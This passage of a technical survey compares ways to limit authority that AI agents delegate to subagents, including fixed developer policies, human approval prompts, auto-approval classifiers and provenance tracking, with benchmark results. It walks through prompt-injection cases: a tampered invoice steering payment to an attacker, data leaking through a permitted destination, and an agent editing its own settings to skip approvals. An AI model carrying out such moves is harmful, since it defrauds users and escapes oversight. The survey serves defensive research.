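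No published study appears to have made this comparison. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed the field in July and found that every enforcement paper in its collection assumed a trustworthy author had written the policy correctly. None examined what happens when the policy is too broad. Some later work comes closer. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) varied the authority at the start of a delegation chain while keeping enforcement the same, but this tests the limit on delegated authority, not the delegator's choices within that limit. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how the identities subagents display can mislead an orchestrator when it decides which of them may act.

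The parts of a defence can be tested separately. *PACE* (2026) did this for another permission system, testing all eight combinations of three components on 1,167 cases. On the AgentDojo cases, attacks succeeded 37.4 percent of the time with no defence. A component called path confinement reduced this to zero on its own, and so did another that verifies capabilities and effects. Testing only the complete system would also have shown zero, but would not have shown that either component was enough by itself. CapScope's role-based completion and its orchestrator's requests could overlap in the same way.

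## Do limits written in advance by developers work better?

Limits that a developer writes before any task begins protect better against a manipulated or misaligned delegator, because the delegator can't change them. They fit individual tasks less well. The developer in the payment example can restrict the root token to 40 approved suppliers, but can't know months ahead that one invoice will require a payment of 480 euros to supplier 17.

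### The Trojan horse argument

Security engineers compared the two approaches for ordinary programs decades ago. Under *discretionary* access control, users and the programs that run on their behalf can decide who may use the files those users control. Under *mandatory* access control, an administrator sets rules that neither users nor their programs can change.

*A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987) illustrates the weakness of discretionary control with an example of two users of one computer. Doe has a sensitive file and has set its access list so that only he can read it. Drake writes a useful program with a hidden function (a *Trojan horse*) and persuades Doe to run it. Because the program runs with Doe's rights, it can read the file and copy the contents into a second file, which Drake has set up so that Doe's programs can write to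 it and Drake can read it. Doe set his access list correctly, but the access rules allow every step the program takes.

Jordan then adds a mandatory rule to the same story. The administrator classes Doe's file as sensitive and Drake's as non-sensitive, and the operating system stops any program running at the sensitive level from writing to a non-sensitive file. The Trojan horse can still read Doe's file, but the system blocks the copy, even if nobody has detected the hidden function. The rule would also stop Doe from copying the file to Drake, even if Doe had a good reason.

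Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998) that mainstream operating systems needed mandatory controls, because an application can change a user's discretionary rules without the user's knowledge, however carefully the user sets them. They added that it makes little difference whether the application is malicious or just flawed.

A delegating model has the same kind of discretion when it writes caveats within the root token, and an injected instruction can turn that discretion against the user, as Drake's hidden function did. Doe could have had someone inspect the program before he ran it, but injected text arrives during the task. A misaligned delegator is more like Jordan's case, because its unwanted aims are there from the start.

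Discretionary limits are still useful despite this argument. Jordan says they give finer control inside the mandatory rules, and notes that capabilities could confine a Trojan horse to the objects someone hands to it. Attenuating tokens confine a manipulated subagent in the same way. Loscocco and colleagues also warned that if mandatory rules are too coarse, security depends on programs with broad privileges. A delegator that can pay any of 40 suppliers is such a program.

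### Fixed rules for agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that applies mandatory control to agents. Before deployment, the developer gives each tool, agent and database fixed labels. A tool's labels record, for example, whether it reads or changes things, how much damage it could do, and whether its output may contain untrusted text. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them and their tools. Each rule specifies a path through this graph and SEAgent's response to it. One rule blocks any call that could do moderate or serious damage and that unfiltered text from outside could have influenced.

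Suppose the developer labels the company's mailbox as an unfiltered outside source and the payment tool as highly sensitive. Once the delegator has read the e-mailed invoice, SEAgent blocks any payment to supplier 31. It does so even if the delegator passes the payment to a subagent, because the graph includes messages between agents, and the rule applies regardless of the permissions the delegator gave the subagent. But SEAgent also blocks the payment to supplier 17. To let agents pay e-mailed invoices, the developer would have to label the mailbox as trusted or write an exception.

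On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14 percent of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's usefulness on other benchmarks, so we don't know how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. On API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would fix both errors but would also let an attacker's text influence sensitive tool calls, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

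SEAgent is less strict than the term "mandatory" suggests. It allows any call that no rule matches, so a hazard the developer forgot goes through. Some rules can ask the user to decide, and the user can choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception. In the tests, a model drafted the labels, and people checked and corrected them.

The published rules offer little protection against a misaligned delegator. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when outside input prompts them to, so most of the rules check for paths that start at an untrusted source. If a delegator labelled as trusted decided on its own to pay supplier 31 before opening any e-mail, no such path would exist, and SEAgent would allow the payment. A fixed limit of 1,000 euros per payment would apply regardless of what the delegator had read.

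### One extra destination

In DelegateGuard, the fixed limits come from a *trusted adapter*, a program outside the models that turns the user's task into a root grant, using templates in the prototype. A grant lists a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may move, and the permitted operations and destinations. When an agent delegates, the new grant must stay within the old one on every item and allow fewer further delegations. A monitor outside the model enforces this and checks each action. If the user cancels the task, the monitor also blocks any further action by a subagent.

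Tran-Truong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker, and a malicious clause in the contract instructs the agents to send parts of it to an outside web address. The worker's grant allows it to send data only to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer.

DelegateGuard was tested on five office workflows with injections in three places and three attack goals, for a total of 45 attacked runs. The goals were to send data outside, to give a subagent authority that its parent lacked, and to act after the user had cancelled the task. Of the two small open models tested, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 runs and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals.

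Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct monitor would have done so, because every attack required something outside the grant. The result shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the injection, but not whether a real grant would be narrow enough.

Their next experiment addresses that question. They kept the monitor fixed, replayed the attacks as scripts without a model, and changed only what the adapter supplied. These are the main results:

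| What the adapter supplied | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| One outside web address added for convenience | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| An unneeded operation added | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| More delegation allowed | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A needed operation left out | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

With the web address added, every attack succeeded except the 15 that relied on a cancelled task. The monitor worked as before, but it was now enforcing a bad grant. The unneeded operation and the extra delegation did no harm because these attacks did not use them, though another attack might.

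A developer who adds such an address to a template therefore exposes every task that uses the template, and nobody may notice, because legitimate work continues as usual. The delegator could still leave the address out of the worker's grant, but would include it if manipulated.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

An agent can leak secrets even when its grant includes only the destinations it needs. In DelegateGuard's code-review workflow, the agents handle details of a security flaw that is still confidential, and they must post a review comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor like theirs can't prevent leaks in this situation. Their Proposition 1 shows that if a monitor ignores the content and length of messages and permits a destination that outsiders can observe, an agent can send a secret there.

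To prove this, we can compare two comments. The first is an ordinary comment that the monitor permits. The second contains the secret instead of the original text, but has the same sender, purpose, operation, data labels and destination. The monitor's decision depends only on these five items, so it must permit the second comment too, and an outsider can then read the secret. The same reasoning showed earlier that a token check can't distinguish a theft by supplier 31 from a genuine order.

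The proof requires the secret message to have the same labels as the harmless one. The labels match if permitted messages may carry the secret's label, or if the agent can leave that label off. Reliable labels could therefore keep some secrets out of public comments, but they would not help in the code-review workflow, where the comment is supposed to use the confidential material.

In another test, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Without a defence, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, only the nine attacked code-review runs did. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret prevented every leak in a separate set of scripted attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

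In those scripted attacks, data leaked exactly as often with a plain list of permitted destinations as with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better in ten further cases, in which a worker acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. So most of the protection against simple data theft came from the short list of destinations, which needs no delegation tokens.

Proposition 1 applies no matter who wrote the limits. If the payment tool accepts a free-text reference, a manipulated agent could pay supplier 17 the correct 480 euros and put a customer's bank details in the reference.

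### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that leaves the delegating model much less to decide. A developer writes the policy for a whole area of work, such as banking. The example policy lets an agent send money once within 30 seconds if the agent already has permission to check the balance. It also treats the recipient as a protected argument. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks the call against these rules and issues a short-lived token if it passes. A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

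An agent can delegate its token only to types of agent that the developer has approved. Let a be the permitted action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The new token, marked with primes, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The delegator can shorten the token's life or reduce the number of calls it allows, but it can't change the action or the resource. In the example policy, the resource is bank transfers in general. This prevents a manipulated delegator from writing a token that names only supplier 31, but it also prevents a sound delegator from limiting the token to supplier 17.

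AgentCap protects the recipient by checking its *provenance*, the record of which source it came from. The developer marks the user's request and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. The policy engine rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it. If the user writes "Pay supplier 17 the 480 euros on its invoice", the engine accepts supplier 17 and rejects supplier 31. If the user writes "Pay the invoice in my inbox", both supplier numbers come only from the invoice, so the engine rejects both. Marking the company's supplier list as trusted would allow the real payment, but it would also allow the theft, because supplier 31 is on the list too.

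The policy engine makes this check when it issues the original token, which doesn't contain the recipient. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe a second check when a subagent uses a delegated token. Without a second check, a manipulated delegator could request a token for a legitimate payment and give that token to a subagent that pays someone else.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 percent with GPT-4o and from 33.23 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also compared it with Progent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

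| | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 81.4% | 73.61% |
| AgentCap, policies written by developers | 78.35% | 74.88% |
| Progent, policies written by a model | 68.04% | 59.64% |

AgentCap also let fewer attacks through than Progent, so Progent's attack success rate must have been above 5.09 percent. Shi and colleagues had measured 1.0 percent. The new test used a different version of AgentDojo and restored two attacks that Progent's released code leaves out, which may explain part of the difference.

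The comparison favours developers partly because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each policy from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. They didn't tailor the policies to the attacks, since they froze them before the test and included nothing about particular injections. But they could make sure that the policies covered the kinds of task the agents would face, and a developer in a real company has no complete list of the requests that agents will receive.

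They also ran each condition only once. Without an attack, the agent completed 76 of the 97 tasks with AgentCap and 66 with Progent, and a second run could change that gap noticeably. The gap under attack is harder to attribute to chance because it comes from 949 runs, although many of them reuse the same user tasks.

Progent and AgentCap differ in what their policies allow as well as in who wrote them. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, Progent blocked legitimate calls because its policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated. AgentCap accepts any protected value that trusted information supports, including one that turns up during the task. A model could also write policies like AgentCap's.

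In the CoDA test, which changed only the policy, the policies that people had revised were safer but let the agent complete fewer banking tasks. Model-written policies also don't always reduce task completion as much as they did in the Progent comparison. *Sapien* (2026) reports that an agent under its generated policies failed at most two more of 20 tasks than an agent with no policy.

The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o show what developers can miss. Some were meant only to make the agent write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or introduced a value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under policies with the same gaps, so the fact that no attacks succeeded against it partly reflects how that model behaved. A stronger attack might exploit those gaps against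 GPT-5.4 too.

### What fixed limits cost

The first drawback is that limits written in advance cover unforeseen tasks poorly. *ActGov* (2026) tested policies that a model had generated from one set of tasks and that then stayed fixed. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the agent completed 76.7 percent of tasks without a defence, 60 percent under policies based on other AgentDyn tasks, and only 10 percent under policies based on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policies, but that is easy to achieve by blocking nearly everything. Developers can avoid blocking unforeseen tasks by forbidding only general hazards, but the fixed list in CapScope's test did that and stopped almost no attacks.

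Fixed rules also need upkeep. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that hand-written checks keep the language model out of security decisions but make the engineer who writes and maintains them the new bottleneck. Some changes that require an update are hard to see. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same. The old rule still matches every call, so it now permits data sharing that the developer never approved.

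Errors in fixed rules are serious because the enforcement point applies the rules exactly as written. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

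Rules can also be too strict. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed checks on an agent that handles airline bookings. One check was right all 161 times it triggered, while another was right only 5 percent of the time.

An attacker can also exploit strict rules. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal and, by default, removes all its permissions after three refusals in a row. An injection that gets the agent to try three forbidden calls in a row could stop the company from paying supplier 17.

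A developer's mistake affects many tasks at once. If a model adds an unneeded destination in one task out of 20, an attacker has to reach the agent during one of those tasks. If a developer adds one to a single template out of 20, every task that uses the template is vulnerable, and an attacker who finds it can return until someone fixes it. (A model may also repeat its mistake on similar requests, which would narrow the difference.)

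However, a developer can look for mistakes before any agent runs. AgentCap includes a program that searches a policy for conflicting rules and for permissions that together would let an agent read sensitive data and send it outside. In a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, the program found that no agent could use the permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. The banking policy had a similar error, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected.

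## Can people choose the limits instead?

People can choose good limits for a single task if they pick the invoice or supplier themselves, but they are poor at spotting a bad limit among the many that an agent asks them to approve. Text in an invoice can mislead a person, but the person often knows things that the invoice's author can't change, such as which company they ordered from. How much this knowledge helps depends on how the system asks the person about the limit.

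When the user writes "Pay the invoice in my inbox", an early limit is as broad as the root token. A person could narrow it in three ways:

| Method | What the person sees | What a manipulated delegator can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a proposed grant | "Allow a subagent to pay supplier 31 up to 5,000 euros?" | The supplier, the amount, the explanation and the number of requests |
| Selecting the invoice | The unpaid invoices in the company's accounts | Any advice it gives before the person chooses |
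| Signing as a third party | A payment request and, ideally, the matching purchase order | Which payment it submits, and the explanation |

### Approving a proposed grant

Agent products often rely on a person to approve the grants that the delegator proposes. If an ordinary program writes the approval dialog from the token, the delegator can't pass off a payment to supplier 31 as one to supplier 17. But the delegator still chose supplier 31, and it may have already told the person that supplier 31 now handles the billing.

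Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Another Anthropic account gives 93 percent. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor waited until partway through each tester's coding session and then replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

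The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less at stake than a real developer. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. A payment of 5,000 euros is also easier to understand than a shell command. But even if accountants did four times as well as the testers, they would still approve nearly half of the bad payments.

An attacker might also be able to tire the approver. An injection could get the delegator to start dozens of harmless subagents, each needing approval, before asking to pay supplier 31.

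People also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had bypassed permissions at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the code editor Cursor that worked only if the developer had disabled approvals. In another case it describes, an injection got the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file and add malicious commands to the list it could run without asking. The rules about when to ask therefore have to be out of the agent's reach, like the root token's key.

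### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to make approval requests both smaller and less frequent. Their system uses OAuth scopes, which are permissions that each cover a group of operations in a service such as Gmail. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it wants to make. An ordinary program then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. If x_v is 1 when the program selects scope v and 0 otherwise, it minimizes

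Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. Simply choosing the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the best set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that would permit them.

MiniScope then prompts the user to refuse the selected scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. A checker outside the model blocks any call that the granted scopes don't cover.

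Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes for the same plans. Three proprietary models from 2025 found a minimal set 70 to 83 percent of the time, and two open models did so 20 to 34 percent of the time. The proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much. MiniScope's own calculation added only 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model. (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set.)

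However, the set is minimal only for the submitted plan, which comes from an untrusted agent. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to answer an e-mail about an event and grants it read-only access. The e-mail contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then requests full access to Gmail, including sending and deleting. The user notices and refuses, which stops both the deletion and the reply. A less attentive user would have approved the request, since replying does require permission to send.

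MiniScope would not prevent the payment to supplier 31, because it would prompt the user to decide whether the agent may make payments, and a user who wants the invoice paid would agree. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use a permitted tool with different arguments. They suggest that an extension could limit a Slack message to one recipient, but they worry that questions this detailed would overwhelm people. They also leave systems with several agents to future work.

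The MiniScope paper simulated three months of Gmail requests from four types of user to estimate how often they would have to give confirmation. The confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 percent. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often with MiniScope as when every operation needed its own permission. No real people took part, so the simulation doesn't show how well people would answer the confirmation requests.

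The description of a grant can mislead even a careful person. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the interface advertised only reading it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded to careless approval by having a model do most of the approving. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier, itself a language model, reviews risky actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89.0 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so asking them to review everything it had approved would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

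Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier checks delegation. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action and keeps most injected text away from it. When the agent tries to start a subagent, the classifier compares the delegated task with the user's request and can refuse it. The check has to happen then because the subagent receives the task as a user message, which any later check would treat as authorized. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, but can only attach a warning to the results.

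If the user wrote "Pay supplier 17 the 480 euros on its invoice", the classifier can reject a subagent that is supposed to pay supplier 31. But if the user wrote "Pay the invoice in my inbox", the classifier can't determine which supplier is correct, because it can't see the invoice. It might well block both payments, since its rules treat a target the agent worked out itself as unauthorized. Anthropic accepts that the classifier can't determine where such a target came from, because hiding content like the invoice shields the classifier from injections.

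The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission.

In a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 percent even with permissions bypassed, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. It is also weak evidence about misaligned delegators, and a classifier built on a similar model may judge them poorly.

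### Selecting the object

A person can also grant authority by choosing what the agent should work on. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, calls this "security by designation" and contrasts it with "security by admonition", his term for warnings and requests for confirmation. His main example is the dialog for opening a file. In most desktop systems at the time, the dialog gave a program the name of the chosen file, and the program could open that file or any other. Yee wanted the dialog to give the program access to only the chosen file. The user would notice no difference, because selecting the file would also grant permission to use it. Designers of capability systems call this kind of trusted dialog a *powerbox*.

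A powerbox applies Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler and also determines how much authority is enough. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that a system can determine this only when a person makes a request through an interface or one part of a program calls another.

In the payment example, a program outside the model would show the user a list of unpaid invoices from the company's accounts. The user clicks on supplier 17's invoice for 480 euros, and the program issues a token for exactly that supplier and amount, so the delegator never proposes a limit. The delegator can still advise the user to choose supplier 31, and an attacker may get a false invoice into the accounts. The protection also weakens if the delegator can sort the list or preselect an entry.

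The user must grant authority through an explicit action that they understand as granting it. H-BRS, a German university, states this requirement in *Explicit Authority*, its summary of an earlier principle of Yee's. For example, a click that opens a preview of the invoice shouldn't also authorize the payment.

Yee argues that designation works better because the user starts the action and so knows what it is for. With a prompt, the program starts the action, and people who are interrupted repeatedly learn to dismiss prompts without reading them. The testers' decline over a session fits this argument, but the experiment tested only prompts, so I would not take it as evidence that designation is reliable.

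Selection suits some tasks better than others. Yee also proposed "mail handles", which would let a program write only to people the user had picked from an address book. That would suit an agent sending a report to Alice. But he accepted that some programs, such as disk-wide search tools, need access to more files than anyone could select. An agent looking for duplicate payments among thousands of invoices has the same need. Letting the agent read them all may be harmless, and the user could then select only the payments to reverse.

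### A third party's signature

Macaroons can require approval from someone who isn't using the agent at all. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the *third-party caveat*, which makes a token valid only together with a signed approval from a named service. Suppose the company adds a caveat to the root token that requires approval from its finance department:

1. The issuer creates a secret key for the caveat and puts two encrypted copies in the token, one for the finance department's service and one for the payment tool.
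2. The agent sends the first copy, which also contains the condition to check, to the finance service.
3. If a finance officer approves, the service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, called a *discharge*.
4. The agent presents the token and the discharge together, and the payment tool verifies both.

The finance officer can also add caveats to the discharge. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, a login service confirms that a user is Bob and limits its approval to a short period and one network address. The finance officer could limit the approval to supplier 17 and exactly 480 euros. The payment tool would then refuse a payment to supplier 31 even if the delegator's own token allowed it.

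These extra caveats matter because a discharge works with any macaroon that contains the same third-party caveat. The agent binds the discharge to a particular token before sending it, so a dishonest recipient can't reuse it with another token. But a manipulated delegator still has the unbound copy and can use it with every token derived from the same root. If the officer had signed a plain "approved", the delegator could use it to pay supplier 31. Even an exact approval, like an exact token, doesn't limit the number of payments.

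The signature proves who approved the payment, but the officer can still approve a bad one. If the officer reads only the delegator's summary, they are in the same position as a user looking at a permission prompt. Checking the purchase order gives them information that the injection didn't reach. The company also has to write the caveat itself, because a manipulated delegator would leave it out or name a service that approves everything.

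### Policy assistants

Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that language models could help users who lack the expertise to write policies. Such a *policy assistant* might talk with the user to fill gaps in the request, or decide when to show a permission screen. They present this as a research opportunity and don't test it.

If an assistant helps the user choose the limits, an attacker may be able to influence the choice, depending on what the assistant has read. An assistant that has seen only "Pay the invoice in my inbox" can ask, "Which supplier do you expect to pay, and roughly how much?" The user's answer then limits the payment, and the attacker has had no influence on the question. An assistant that has read an invoice the attacker tampered with could ask, "Supplier 31 now handles supplier 17's billing. Shall I allow the payment?" The user would formally choose the limit, but by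 answering a question the attacker had written. A misaligned assistant could ask the same question without any injection.

The clean assistant is less helpful when the user doesn't know the answer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same conflict for a browser agent that comments on an issue in a software project and is then asked to summarize it. Erasing what the agent has read before setting the new policy is safe, but discards information the agent may need. They think policy languages with formal rules could help by showing how a change affects the agent's total authority. Progent's solver does this for expansions of authority, but it would not flag a narrowing to supplier 31.

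Letting the assistant decide when to ask the user is riskier, because a manipulated assistant can help the attacker by not asking. A safer system would use fixed rules to determine when it must ask, and the assistant could add questions but not skip required ones. Too many added questions would tire the user, so the system would also need to limit how many the assistant can add.

### Once per task or for every delegation

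The evidence favours asking once per task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, although 39 percent isn't a detection rate, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. The testers' results suggest that many people stop reading individual prompts.

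Asking a person once helps only if the answer sets a narrow limit. In the earlier expected-loss example, the bound was 341 euros when only the delegator narrowed the subagent's token. If a person reviews every grant and payment, and stops 13.6 percent of the harmful ones from a manipulated delegator, the bound falls to 307 euros. If the person instead starts by limiting the entire task to 480 euros for supplier 17, the bound falls to 115 euros. Even if only one person in six set that limit and the others left the root token's limits unchanged, the average bound would be about 304 euros. The comparison assumes that people judge payments about as well as the testers judged commands.

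A mistake in that single approval affects the whole task, just as one unneeded web address in the root grant did in DelegateGuard's test. So the person should select specific objects where possible, preferably from records the delegator can't edit.

The system would have to ask the person again when a task needs more authority than they first allowed. That should be rare for predictable work, since only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. A separate confirmation also makes sense for a few actions with serious consequences, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

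## Can checking where a limit's values came from make the model's choice safe?

Checking the source of each value can stop a manipulated delegator from writing the attacker's supplier into a token, but it can't detect a poor choice among values the company trusts.

The token for supplier 31 passed the subset check because 31 is on the root token's list. A provenance check, like AgentCap's check on recipients, is an additional test that an ordinary program runs before it signs the token. The program looks up the source of every value that determines who gets money or how much, and refuses to sign if an attacker could have written that source.

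An early limit works just as well for that request, since a model that had read only the user's sentence would already have ruled out supplier 31. The provenance check is more useful when the delegator has to find the right value during the task. Suppose the user writes "Pay for purchase order 88", without naming a supplier. An early limit then has to allow all 40. The delegator looks up the order in the company's records, which list supplier 17 and 480 euros, and then opens the invoice, which lists supplier 31. If the company trusts its order records, the check accepts 17 and refuses 31.

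### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks sources in this way for tool calls. It uses two language models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension that adds temporal logic, describes how the original works. Applied to purchase order 88, the steps are:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in restricted Python that looks up the order, takes the supplier and amount from it, and makes the payment.
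2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the program needs something from free text, such as the due date on the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value that lists its sources and who may read it.
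5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

An injection in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a payment, because the planning model has already written the program, but it can still change the quarantined model's answers. If the program takes the supplier from the invoice, that model may return 31 as the supplier, and only the attached record shows where the number came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case in a formal model, where a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted e-mail and the address keeps its untrusted label. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would refuse the call.

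### FIDES and its integrity labels

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the model plan one step at a time. Each piece of data has an *integrity label*, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is labeled U. Whatever a model writes is therefore labeled U if anything in its context is U. An agent that has read the invoice can't make a trusted payment to anyone, even the supplier the user named.

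To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model. The model receives the name of a variable instead of the invoice's text, and it can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. The planning model's context stays trusted unless it opens the variable. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body.

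Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with checks. The ordinary agent with checks also let none through. Hiding the text therefore added no security in this test once the checks were on, but in most areas it let the agent complete more tasks:

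| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A stronger model can recover some of the tasks lost to the checks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks was 16 percentage points, up from 8 with GPT-4o. But a stronger model can't recover every task, because FIDES blocks some by design. These include many of the banking tasks, which ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, much like "Pay the invoice in my inbox".

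The labels in this test were also better than a company could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it, whereas a company has to guess which fields an attacker will use. One banking task shows how hard that is. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but not descriptions. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change.

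### PACT and the role of each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, make the required trust depend on what an argument does. Their system, PACT, gives each tool a contract that assigns its arguments to one of six roles:

- *target*, such as a recipient or a web address
- *command*
- *credential*
- *content*, such as the body of an e-mail
- *selector*, which picks an object
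- *control*, which changes how the tool behaves

PACT ranks sources in four levels, from highest to lowest: trusted constants, the user, tool outputs, and outside text. A value made from several sources gets the lowest of their levels, and PACT keeps the full list of sources. Each argument's contract sets the minimum level its value must have. For a payment, the supplier would be a target and the free-text reference would be content. PACT would then let the model copy the invoice's number into the reference, but not take the supplier from the invoice.

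Fan and colleagues argue that CaMeL and FIDES judge a tool call only as a whole, and they prove that any such check must either block some legitimate calls or allow some attacks. The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to either system as designed. CaMeL's policies receive a separate record for each argument, and in their paper on FIDES, Costa and colleagues give the example of a trusted recipient with an untrusted message. PACT's more practical contribution is generating the contracts automatically from the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments.

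The researchers ran all three systems on AgentDojo with five models. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| | User tasks completed | Injected tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 24 of 27 |
| FIDES | 55.7% | 24 of 27 |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 27 of 27 |
| PACT | 46.4% | 27 of 27 |

CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models but completed only 11.3 to 30.9 percent of the tasks. PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL on every model. According to the published table, it also stopped every attack, though the paper's text gives a slightly lower rate for two models.

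This comparison is weak evidence about security, because the undefended agents already resisted at least 24 of the 27 injected tasks. It may also be unfair to the competing systems. FIDES did no better than no defence on any of the five models, although Costa and colleagues had reduced 152 successful injections to none with it. The version that Fan and colleagues ran probably enforced different policies from the original. CaMeL's low completion rates warrant similar caution because they come from the same test setup.

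### Checking a grant instead of a call

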